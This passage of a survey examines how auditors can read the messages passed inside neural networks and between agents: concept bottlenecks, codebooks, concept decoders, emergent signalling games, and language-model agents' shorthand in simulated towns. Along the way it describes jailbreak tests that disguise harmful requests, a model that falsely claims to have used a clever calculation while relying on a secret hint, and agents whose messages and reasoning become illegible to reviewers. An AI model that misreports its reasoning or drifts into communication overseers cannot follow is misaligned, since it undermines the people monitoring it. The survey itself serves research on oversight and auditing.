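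Hard concepts lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, two designs with hard concepts identified only 24.2% of the objects in MPI3D and 29.7% of those in Shapes3D, about the same as the models with a strong penalty.

Designers can recover the accuracy by adding a side channel. Makonnen and colleagues describe a 2022 design by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez that keeps the named concepts hard and adds a separate hard channel for whatever the list omits. This confines the extra information to a known place, and a side channel with ten yes-or-no values can carry at most 10 bits. But those values have no names, so the auditor has to work out what they mean. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that the side channel also makes the model harder to interpret and correct. Koh and colleagues had similarly objected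 that when a model uses both the concepts and the image, changing one concept no longer isolates its effect, because the receiver has other information about the same image.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. A list of concepts is complete only if the image adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known, so that I(Y;X|C) is close to zero. Complete lists are hard to produce because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Even lists generated without human labels usually leave a model less accurate than an ordinary network. If the list is incomplete, a message that contains only the concepts cannot support full accuracy. The paper also cites user studies in which people preferred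 accuracy to interpretability.

The proposed alternative is benign leakage. Each concept's part of the message consists of a component that a correction changes and a remainder R that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C), so the remainders supply what the concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** the component that a correction changes contributes about as much to predicting Y as the true concept would.

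In the wing example, the sender could pass 1 for "wing present" and a second number that distinguishes birds from aeroplanes. Correcting the wing value would then leave the second number unchanged.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss, computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. The lowest value that this loss can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

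The data fix H(Y|C), so reducing the loss increases I(Y;R|C), as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that corrections are already localised and that the receiver is flexible enough. Espinosa Zarlenga only hypothesises that localisation arises because training favours simple solutions, and reading each concept from where corrections insert it is simpler for the receiver.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with 22 concepts instead of 112. It compared an independently trained model that had only those 22 concepts with a model that also had a side route of 500 unlabelled numbers and was trained with the extra loss.

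| | 22 concepts only | With 500 unlabelled numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Birds identified | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| AUC for predicting concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The model with the side route also responded better to corrections. Similar models trained without the extra loss barely improved or got worse when corrected. Even an ordinary network not trained to predict concepts became correctable when Espinosa Zarlenga applied the extra loss to 22 of its neurons. The same general pattern held on four other datasets for models whose leaked information survives a correction. But on animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, models that could leak information only through the concept values still lost accuracy when corrected.

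This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can ruin corrections when the list is incomplete and the training unsuitable. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts as legitimate the concern that leaked information may include spurious cues, with consequences for fairness and privacy, but sets it aside because all neural networks share the problem. Another concession is that a user can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, though an incomplete list prevents this anyway. A model without leakage would offer an equally partial explanation and be less accurate.

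That last step is less convincing for an auditor. When the receiver gets only 22 hard concepts, the model is less accurate, but the auditor can see everything the receiver gets. The leaky model's extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come with 500 numbers that nobody has interpreted.

Espinosa Zarlenga answers that the two receivers use the concepts in much the same way. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both receivers. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting weights shared 4.5, and a leaky model without the extra loss shared 2.0 with the independent one. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, so this comparison doesn't show how often the named concepts decide the answer. An auditor could find out by swapping the 500 numbers between photographs, leaving the named concepts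 in place, and counting how many answers change.

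## Discrete codes and sparse concept lists passed between modules

Hard concepts limit each value to yes or no, but someone has to choose and label the concepts before training. Vector quantisation also restricts the sender to a fixed set of messages, but their meanings are learned during training, so the auditor gets a finite list of messages without definitions.

### Replacing a vector with a codebook entry

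A network with vector quantisation has a codebook, a list of vectors that it learns during training. Whenever the sender outputs a vector h, the network finds the nearest codebook entry and passes that on instead:

message = eₒ, where o is the value of j that minimises |h − eⱼ|

The message is equivalent to the entry's number. A choice among 512 entries carries at most log₂ 512 = 9 bits, whatever the width of the vectors.

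Such a channel is hard to train directly because a small change in h usually leaves the nearest entry the same, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the sender. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, adjusts the sender as if the receiver had been given h itself. Extra penalties pull h and the chosen entry towards each other, which keeps this approximation reasonable.

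Nine bits are too few for many tasks, so designers often cut the vector into segments and quantise each one separately. Eight segments, each with 512 possible entries, together carry up to 72 bits, enough for about 4.7 × 10²¹ different messages. An auditor can't list them all but can study the 512 entries one at a time, or 4,096 combinations of entry and position if an entry may mean different things in different segments. This works only if each segment's meaning doesn't depend on the others.

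Designers can also combine a codebook with a penalty on information. In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022), the sender outputs a Gaussian distribution, as in the deep variational bottleneck. The network then draws a random sample from it and replaces the sample with the nearest codebook entry. The penalty lowers the average amount of information sent, and the codebook limits the amount in every message, including rare ones that might otherwise carry much more than the average.

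### Modules that share a vocabulary or a memory

In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) hoped that a shared vocabulary would help neural network modules communicate, just as the word "cat" lets people talk about cats even though each has a slightly different idea of one. They split each message into G segments and quantised every segment with the same codebook of L entries, which gives L^G possible messages.

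One question was whether quantising messages helped networks handle situations unlike their training data. A network trained on five-object scenes to predict how objects move when pushed did better with quantised messages when tested on scenes with two or three objects. Quantisation also raised a transformer's accuracy on questions about pairs of objects in an image from 76% to 88% when each message was split into eight segments. The average score for predicting movement rose in all eight Atari games, although only five of the reported p-values are below 0.05.

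These experiments measured performance and didn't examine what the codebook entries meant. A shared codebook would save an auditor a lot of work if each entry meant the same thing whichever module sent it, but better performance doesn't establish that. Liu and colleagues quantised messages only in the transformer's last two layers, so any earlier layers could still exchange unrestricted vectors.

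*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) limits where modules can communicate rather than which messages they can send. The modules compete to write to a small shared memory, and every module then reads from it. An attention mechanism compares the contents of each memory slot with what each module offers and gives more weight to the best matches. In a self-driving car, for example, a module that detects a child in the street could use the shared memory to override routine steering.

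Goyal and colleagues compared this design with pairwise communication on several tasks, and argued that limited capacity encourages modules to specialise and coordinate. They studied how well the modules work together, not whether an outsider can read the memory. The memory's slots hold continuous vectors, so using few slots doesn't limit the channel to a few bits, and the design does nothing to give the vectors readable meanings.

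With the workspace, an auditor would still know where to look. Twenty modules that communicate in pairs have 190 links, and the workspace replaces them with one shared memory. In one version, only the few highest-scoring modules can write at each step, so the auditor can also record which ones did. In the other version, every module contributes at least a little to every slot.

### Codebooks inside a language model

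In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman tried to interpret the codebook entries. They added codebooks to trained language models, then trained the models further. These models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention heads add information from other tokens to this vector, and feedforward blocks add the result of processing the vector itself.

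Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on the outputs of the attention heads, the feedforward blocks, or both. Each codebook usually had 10,000 entries, and the network replaced each output with the sum of the k entries most similar to it. The capacity is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k entries, which is 14 bits for one entry, 91 for eight and 804 for a hundred. An ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits.

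Tamkin and colleagues first used an artificial task with a known answer. A simple machine moves at random between 100 numbered states, each leading to ten others, and the network has to predict the next digit in the sequence of state numbers. With one active entry per codebook, they found entries that identified particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Other entries identified a state together with the digit after it. There are 686 such combinations but only 128 neurons in a layer, so the codebooks had separated features that would otherwise be in superposition.

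Swapping entries showed that the network used them. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the entries in all the feedforward layers with those for a different state, the network's predictions nearly matched its predictions for that state. Changing only one layer had a much smaller effect, because several layers held the same information. An auditor who swapped one entry at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the network did not use it.

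Some entries responded to several states, especially in later layers. These states tended to have similar next digits, so the network was merging inputs that implied similar predictions, as the information bottleneck would. An auditor who named such an entry after one state would misread it whenever another state occurred. Other entries followed no pattern that the researchers could find. Many never appeared in testing. The last feedforward layer used only 247 of its 10,000 entries. This shortens the auditor's list, but an unused entry could still matter if a rare input selected it.

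The readable version was also much worse at the task. It produced valid moves between states about 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the original network and 96% for a version with codebooks on the attention heads alone.

The cost was smaller but still substantial in a language model trained on Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Capacity per codebook | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights, no codebooks | – | 50.5% |
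| Same, 64 entries per attention head | 555 bits | 48.4% |
| Same, 8 entries per attention head | 91 bits | 46.7% |
| Same, 100 entries per feedforward block | 804 bits | 42.5% |
| 160 million weights, no codebooks | – | 46.8% |

With eight entries per head, the model was about as accurate as a model less than half its size. A codebook model of this size also ran at about half the normal speed, even with a fast search for the nearest entries.

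To interpret an entry, Tamkin and colleagues collected text that activated it and looked for a common theme. They found entries for months, names beginning with B, and fighting. The fighting entry could respond to "the" in a sentence about a quarrel without responding to "quarrel" itself, possibly because the network stores information at nearby words.

The researchers then picked entries by hand that seemed to represent a topic and activated them while the model wrote. Activating one football entry in each relevant codebook raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%, and replacing all the active entries in those codebooks raised it to 95%. This confirms that the hand-picked entries affect the topic, but it doesn't show that they convey nothing else.

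The codebooks also left a large route around them, because the residual stream carries each token's own information from layer to layer without quantisation. Information passing between tokens does have to cross a codebook when every attention head has one, since the heads are the only link between tokens. But the codebooks together are not very narrow. With 16 heads in each of 24 layers and 91 bits per head, they can add about 35,000 bits per token, more than twice what one unrestricted vector can hold.

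*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes a later image system that closed the side route by giving the receiver only discrete descriptions. The sender describes each image with at most 16 of 1,024 learned concepts, such as parts of an animal. It assigns every location in the image to one of these concepts and adds a quantised attribute for how each part looks. The receiver reconstructs the output of a larger vision network from this description. A simple classifier trained on the reconstruction identified 83.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83.4% using the original network's output.

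This is much better than the earlier trade-off between discreteness and accuracy, but the concepts alone don't explain the improvement. Removing the attributes, which have no names, lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. The map of locations can also carry more information than the choice of concepts. Choosing 16 concepts takes about 116 bits, while assigning them to even a 16-by-16 grid could take another 1,024. In a study with 120 people, participants who saw examples of a concept picked the matching region of a new image from four options only 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 53% for two older methods.

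### Predictive Concept Decoders

Codebooks change the network that an auditor wants to understand. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) left the language model they studied, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unchanged and built a channel from it to a decoder, a second network that answers questions about it. An encoder converts the model's activations into a list of active concepts. The decoder is a copy of the same model with a small set of extra trainable weights, and it receives the list along with a question in ordinary English.

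The encoder never receives the question, so it has to send concepts that are useful for many questions. Any information the decoder has about a particular prompt must come from the concept list or the wording of the question, because the decoder never receives the original activations.

For each token, the encoder scores 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The choice of concepts can convey up to 196 bits. The 16 remaining scores are continuous, and at 16 bits of precision each, they can convey another 256 bits. The original vector of 4,096 numbers could hold 65,536 bits at that precision, so the channel is much narrower, but more than half of its capacity is in the scores rather than the choice of concepts. A prompt of 100 tokens produces a list of 1,600 items, which is a lot for an auditor to read.

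Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on unlabeled web text. They split each passage into three 16-token segments. Llama read the first two, the encoder compressed Llama's activations from the second, and the decoder used the resulting concepts to predict the third. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use, so the researchers added a training term that revives inactive concepts, and this kept over 90% in use. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as marital status.

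In the readability test, an automated system wrote a description of each concept from examples that strongly activated it. Another model used only the description to predict how strongly the concept would respond to new text. The readability score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over 400 concepts. It improved with more training but began to level off after about 100 million tokens. With less than 36 million tokens of training, the concepts scored higher than features from sparse autoencoders trained on the same text. With more training, sparse autoencoders that kept 50 active features scored higher than the concepts.

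The decoder was tested on gender and age, which its training questions had not covered. After at least 36 million tokens of initial training, it was about as accurate as LatentQA, a similar decoder that receives the full activations. Replacing the encoder with a frozen sparse autoencoder gave poor results. But when Huang and colleagues added a known concept to Llama's activations, the sparse autoencoder had more active features with descriptions directly relevant to that concept than the encoder did. The list that is easiest for a person to read may therefore not be the most useful to the decoder.

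One of their examples shows how a description can miss what a concept conveys. A user asked about hormonal imbalances, and the decoder had to say which gender Llama was assuming. The concepts the researchers picked out as relevant to the answer "male" had descriptions mentioning the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the conversation. An auditor who took the descriptions literally would think Llama was processing particular names.

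Huang and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse. They asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about and counted how often it mentioned the harmful request. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned it 50% of the time, while every other method scored below 30%. When the prompt split the request between characters in a word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the rate at which the decoder mentioned it, which shows that much of the evidence in the activations had not been getting through.

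The bottleneck also hid some evidence when Llama used a secret hint to answer questions about prime numbers. When asked directly, Llama often claimed to have used a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint most often without the bottleneck. With 16 concepts, it had noticeable success only after 72 million tokens of training. An auditor therefore can't treat a missing concept as proof that the model lacks the information.

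The concept list lets an auditor check what an answer is based on. After Llama refused 50 harmful requests, Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. About half the answers mentioned legal liability, although Llama usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of the 50 cases, the strongest concepts included one described as "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts". They consider the description independent support because a separate process wrote it.

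This evidence is weak. The concept also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be active for many harmless requests. Because the decoder takes the concept as input, agreement between the concept and the decoder's answer may show only how the decoder reached that answer, not why Llama refused. The auditor would need to suppress the concept in Llama and see whether Llama still refused.

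The evidence is stronger for a different error, Llama's claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had earlier found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected such errors. That experiment, rather than the agreement between decoder and concepts, shows that dates were part of the cause.

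### Whether legible checkpoints are enough

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that designers should build readable checkpoints into a model instead of trying to interpret its activations afterwards. A checkpoint is an intermediate result that people can understand without extra tools, and changing it must change the computation that follows. For example, a customer service system might have to record the refund amount before paying it, so that an auditor can inspect and correct the amount.

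Yang calls several such checkpoints the minimum sufficient for auditing a large language model. Tools that explain an output afterwards can't prevent it, and a single checkpoint can't show which step of a long computation went wrong. Making every part of the model readable would be too restrictive because it would rule out superposition, which the network can still use outside the checkpoints.

This position paper reports no experiments, and its arguments for using several checkpoints don't show that those checkpoints are sufficient. Yang requires the later computation to depend on the checkpoint but allows it to use other information too. Swapping codebook entries in Tamkin and colleagues' work changes the model's behaviour, even though the residual stream carries other information past them. In the refund system, the amount could be correct while a hidden vector causes the next module to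 delay payment to certain customers.

A readable value can also have a second meaning, as in concept bottleneck models. For example, if the system writes refunds to the penny, a later module could learn to treat £40.00 and £40.01 differently. The last digit alone can carry up to 3.3 bits.

Checkpoints are more convincing as a way to control specific actions. If the payment software receives only the amount and always pays exactly that, an auditor can block any refund above £100 without understanding how the network chose it. Explaining the choice is harder, and Yang acknowledges that nobody has built a vocabulary of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose language model. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write one by hand, shows how difficult this is. Learned vocabularies don't have to be written by hand, but the auditor must find out what each symbol means.

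## Message codes invented by cooperating networks

The codebooks and concept lists in the previous section were parts that designers added to a model. Researchers in emergent communication instead give two separate networks a set of symbols with no preset meaning, train them to solve a task together, and study the code that develops. Their experiments test whether a narrow channel of discrete symbols becomes legible when the networks are not trained to make it legible.

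### The signalling game

Most of these experiments use a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. One network, the sender, sees an object and emits one or more symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The other, the receiver, gets the symbols, sometimes along with several candidate objects, and has to identify the object the sender saw. If it does, both networks get the same reward.

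The reward depends only on success, so any code that gives each object its own symbol scores equally well. With 64 objects and 64 symbols, there are 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, such codes. A person might find a few of them easy to learn, but they earn no more reward than the rest.

Discrete symbols pose the same training problem as codebook entries, and researchers usually handle it in one of two ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the sender picks symbols partly at random and training makes the ones that led to a reward more likely. The other is Gumbel-Softmax, which passes a blend of several symbols during training. A temperature setting controls how closely the blend resembles a single symbol.

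### Questions and answers about coloured shapes

By 2017, several groups had reported that networks developed codes people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, examined how easily such codes develop. In their game, one network, the answerer, sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. The other, the questioner, can't see the object but has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The questioner sends a symbol and the answerer replies with one. After two of these exchanges, the questioner names the attributes. The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

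With 64 symbols each, the networks learned the training objects almost perfectly, but the answerer's replies mostly did not depend on the questions. Its two symbols together formed a code for the whole object. The networks had not learned codes for new objects, so the questioner named both attributes of these objects correctly only 25.6% of the time.

Kottur and colleagues then reduced the questioner's vocabulary to three symbols, one for each attribute, and the answerer's to 12, one for each value. That was just enough for a code a person could read, but the networks developed a different one. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes it needed, and the answerer used its two symbols together to indicate one of the 16 possible pairs of values. The second answer had no meaning apart from the first, so an auditor could not have decoded the messages by defining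 the symbols one at a time.

Kottur and colleagues could read the code only after they cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner then used Y to ask about shape, X for colour and Z for style. The answer 1 always meant blue after a question about colour and triangle after one about shape. With these definitions, the researchers could predict a plausible dialogue about an object the networks had never seen. The networks named both attributes correctly for 74.4% of unseen objects, and most remaining errors were wrong answers to the right questions.

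Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. Two symbols from a vocabulary of four carry 4 bits, just enough for two attributes with four values each, but the 16 pairs of symbols could still have been matched to the 16 pairs of values in any way. Without memory, the answerer couldn't tell the first round from the second, so each answer had to make sense without the other. Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. An auditor also needs to see the questions to tell whether an answer of 1 meant blue or triangle.

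### Codes that work on noise

The objects in that game had only the properties people had given them, whereas photographs give networks much more to communicate about. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which both networks see the same two photographs of different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. Both networks receive each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers from an image classifier.

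The networks learned to communicate in 96 of 100 training runs. To test whether their symbols named kinds of object, which always differed between the two photographs, Bouchacourt and Baroni measured which images each network represented as similar. The sender's similarities correlated at 0.98 with the receiver's, but at only 0.33 with those in the classifier's original numbers. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the original numbers to −0.27 in the sender. A cabin and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

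Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random numbers. The receiver still picked the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For more than 99% of the random pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target. This suggests that the sender was comparing the two inputs rather than describing one of them. If a symbol means something like "the brighter one", the same photograph gets different symbols depending on what appears beside it. An auditor who collected all the target photographs for that symbol would find no kind of object common to them.

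In a harder version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and the best pair of networks scored 83% on this task and 87% on noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni's suggestion that the networks had not extracted any information about concepts seems too strong for this version. The networks could not have reached 83% unless their symbols depended on something that photographs of the same kind of object tend to share, even if it has no name. The noise test shows that the code can work without concepts, but its symbols may still carry information about them when the inputs are photographs.

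### Long messages that carry little information

Human languages tend to give common words short forms. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks do the same. The sender had to identify one of 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. It could use up to 30 symbols per message from an alphabet of 40, including a symbol that marks the end.

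| Code | Average message length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.29 |
| Common Arabic words | 3.14 |
| Common English words | 3.68 |
| Networks, with a penalty on length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks, no penalty | 29.40 |

Without a penalty on length, nearly all the messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common inputs had the longest ones. Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the receiver. Untrained senders had no preference for long messages, but untrained receivers represented long messages more distinctly than shorter codes or human words. The code had adapted to the receiver, and nothing in training favored shorter messages. Adding the penalty shortened the messages but also made training fail more often.

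A message of 30 symbols from this alphabet can carry about 150 bits, but these messages carried far less. They only needed to identify which of these 1,000 inputs was meant, which takes about 7.5 bits on average, however long the messages are. Much of the extra length came from repeating the same symbol. Auditors therefore can't infer from a long message that its content is complicated.

Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, directly measured how much information the messages carried. In their main game, the sender sees an 8-bit number, and the receiver sees only some of its bits and has to output the whole number. The message is one of 1,024 symbols, so it can carry up to 10 bits. When the receiver lacked three bits, the messages carried close to three, although the sender always saw all eight and had no penalty for sending more. If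 the entropy of the messages started too high, it fell during training towards the minimum needed for the task, and if it started too low, it rose. The same happened in a game where the networks sorted pairs of handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes.

The effect was stronger at low temperatures, when the training messages were closer to single symbols. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute it partly to the difficulty of coordinating a complicated code through a discrete channel. When they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, those with a continuous channel learned almost all of the labels. Those with a low-temperature channel were still well below 20% accuracy after 200 passes through the data.

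They analysed only successful training runs, which may make the pattern look tidier than it is. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) generated a much wider variety of codes and found a correlation of 0.57 between task success and entropy. It does not describe this as strict entropy minimisation.

The tendency towards simple messages helps explain the results with photographs. Naming one of about 500 kinds of object takes roughly 9 bits, whereas comparing two images by brightness takes only a few. Kharitonov and colleagues conclude that we should not expect networks to develop a richer code than the task requires. The messages also leave out information the receiver already has. In the number game, an auditor with a perfect dictionary of the symbols could learn which bits the receiver was missing, but couldn't reconstruct the whole number without the receiver's other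 input.

### Why a readable code may need spare capacity

A code is compositional here if each attribute has its own part of the message. A code with the minimum number of bits may not have room for this. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, give the example of five shapes and five colours. The 25 combinations fit into 5 bits, but separate fields for shape and colour take 3 bits each, or 6 in total.

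Their experiment used six attributes with ten values each, which makes a million combinations. Numbering the combinations takes 20 bits, while six separate fields take 24. They trained networks of different sizes with channels of 19 to 25 bits and measured how well the codes separated the attributes:

re = min over p of (1/N) · Σ H(Cᵢ | z[pᵢ]) / H(Cᵢ)

Here N is the number of attributes, Cᵢ is one attribute, and p assigns each attribute its own share z[pᵢ] of the message's bits. The score is the average fraction of uncertainty about an attribute that remains after reading its share, under the best assignment. In the earlier example with cubes and balls, the code with one bit for shape and one for size has a score of 0. If the second bit instead mixes shape and size, the score is 0.5, because that bit alone carries no information about size.

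No network succeeded with 20 bits or fewer. Some of the larger networks succeeded with fewer than 24, which is possible only if some bits mix attributes. At 24 bits, some runs scored exactly 0, and an auditor could describe their codes with six tables of 16 entries instead of one table of 16.8 million. Four extra bits made that difference, so a designer who shrinks a channel to the smallest size that works may rule out a readable code.

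Resnick and colleagues expected that networks that were too small couldn't learn the structure, and that networks that were too large would memorise the training examples instead. They found evidence only for the lower limit on size. One network with 971,400 weights got every training example right and every validation example wrong, but such cases were rare, and networks with up to about 1.5 million weights showed no general decline. They left open whether much larger networks would behave differently. A large enough network also didn't guarantee a readable code, since runs with the same settings could produce different results.

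### What colour words suggest about legibility

Human vocabularies are compressed too, and people can read them. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) measured how efficiently languages name colours. The data came from speakers of American English and of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies, who had named 330 coloured chips.

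They represented the colour a speaker has in mind as a distribution over similar colours, because perception is imprecise. They then applied the bottleneck trade-off, measuring a word's complexity by the information it carries about this distribution and its accuracy by the information it gives a listener about the colour. All the languages came close to the theoretical limit, with an average shortfall of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour words. The best artificial vocabularies also divided up colours much as real languages do, and varying the single weight β accounted for much of the difference between languages. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach beyond colour and finds that efficient systems for naming animals reproduce parts of a known hierarchy.

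A compressed code can therefore still use categories that people recognise. But Zaslavsky and colleagues built human perception into their calculation by using a standard map of which colours look alike to people. Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks represented a cabin as similar to a telephone, and efficient categories based on such similarities would have no human names. Even when the categories match, the words are arbitrary, so an English speaker can't understand a colour word in another language without seeing which colour chips it covers.

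In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tucker and colleagues trained artificial agents with the same trade-off, using the penalised codebook from the previous section. Such a penalty can discourage needless distinctions, but the choice of symbols remains as arbitrary as the choice of words in a human language.

### Signalling without listening

Even if an auditor has worked out the code, the receiver may not be using it. In one version of Kharitonov and colleagues' number game, the receiver already had all eight bits of the number, yet the sender's messages still carried considerable information about it. When the researchers shuffled the messages among the inputs, accuracy barely changed, so the receiver had been ignoring them.

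Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, introduced the terms "positive signalling", meaning that the message depends on what the sender saw or goes on to do, and "positive listening", meaning that the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. They found that most measures then in use detected only signalling.

In one experiment, pairs of networks were trained on games in which each network chose an action and a payoff table visible to both determined their rewards. The payoffs changed every round, and the networks could exchange messages before acting. One network seemed to announce its next move. In the smallest games, the mutual information between its message and its action was 0.202, well above the level for random messages.

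Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other network saw it. The networks' chosen messages could no longer influence each other, yet the mutual information was 0.198, practically the same as before. The correlation arose because each network used the same hidden layers to choose its actions and messages. When separate networks chose the actions and the messages, the mutual information fell to 0.028. In the original setup, changing the message had almost no effect on the other network's choice in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The payoffs already provided most of the information needed to predict the other network's move.

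An auditor who read those messages could have predicted the sender's actions quite well and wrongly concluded that the networks were coordinating through the channel. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and overlook messages that the receiver does use. If the best response to a message depends on the payoffs, a receiver that always uses the message may still choose each action equally often after each message, so the messages and the receiver's actions look unrelated when averaged over many games.

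Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message while keeping the rest of the receiver's input fixed, which is the same swapping test that the depot auditor used. Blanking out the messages is less reliable, because an unfamiliar input can disrupt the receiver even if the messages contained nothing useful.

### Shorthand in Emergence's simulated towns

Unlike the networks in these games, which start with meaningless symbols, agents built on large language models start with English. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that such agents had moved away from English in simulated towns run by Emergence, an AI company in New York. The agents in these towns hold jobs, earn money, vote and remember past events. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post about the findings, describes a 16-day run with 80 agents in eight towns. Seven towns each used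 a single model, and the eighth used a mixture.

Human reviewers reportedly couldn't follow about 55% of the messages from Gemini agents in the first days, about 50% from OpenAI's models, over 40% from Claude and about 20% from DeepSeek. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents stayed mostly readable. Some phrases took on fixed meanings that nobody had assigned. Agents in the mixed town used "cold read" 1,472 times for a check by someone with no stake in the result. OpenAI agents used "clean null" when they had looked for a signal, confirmed there was none, and counted its absence as evidence.

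The reported observations don't establish that the agents were hiding anything, although the word "secret" in press coverage such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) implies that they were. SmarterArticles argues that the agents' coinages, which don't look like a cipher, are compressed English. It cites a Claude agent's description of a paper that "ate three cold hands", which makes sense once the reader knows what a cold read is and that the paper had been through three independent reviews. Professional jargon is equally hard for outsiders to follow.

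The blog compares the coverage with that of a 2017 Facebook experiment, in which two negotiating agents began sending repetitive strings because their training did not reward grammatical English. The researchers changed the training to keep the messages readable, and news stories described the change as a panicked shutdown of an AI with its own language.

Shorthand can be a problem for auditors even if it isn't secret. Eadicicco's *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (2026) reports similar concerns about the reasoning text that models write while working. METR, a nonprofit that investigates AI incidents, examined about 1,300 transcripts of such reasoning after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, fears that such evidence could become unintelligible. Jacob Andreas of MIT notes that illegible reasoning might be the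 best way for a model to meet a training goal such as taking fewer steps.

The percentages from Emergence's towns are the shares of messages that reviewers couldn't follow. They don't show how many of those messages the reviewers could have read with a glossary, or how much the messages influenced other agents. Comparing readers with and without a glossary would help answer the first question, and swapping messages would help answer the second. Emergence has published the towns' rules, configuration files and replays. But by 23 September it had announced the full transcripts without releasing them, and its two preprints had not been peer reviewed, so outsiders could not yet check the claims about language.

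## Channels found inside trained transformers

Emergence's agents and the networks in signalling games communicate through channels that their designers gave them. Ordinary transformers are not designed with narrow channels, but researchers have found parts of trained transformers that communicate through a few directions of a much wider vector, and have tested what information those directions carry.

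### The residual stream

Every layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream, a running vector for each token, and adds its output back to that vector. The vector is thus the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. In GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often study, the vector has 768 numbers. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts it into a score for every token that could come next.

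The individual numbers in the stream need not mean anything on their own. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* explains that, because layers read and write linearly, one could rotate the stream and the weights together without changing the model's behaviour, as with the two-number bottleneck messages. Suppose one layer signals a repeated name by adding 1 to the first number, and a later layer reads only that number. After a 45° rotation, the earlier layer adds 0.71 to each of the first two numbers. The later layer multiplies each by 0.71 and adds the results, which again gives 1. Both versions fit the architecture equally well, so an auditor has to look for meaningful directions, which may not line up with individual numbers.

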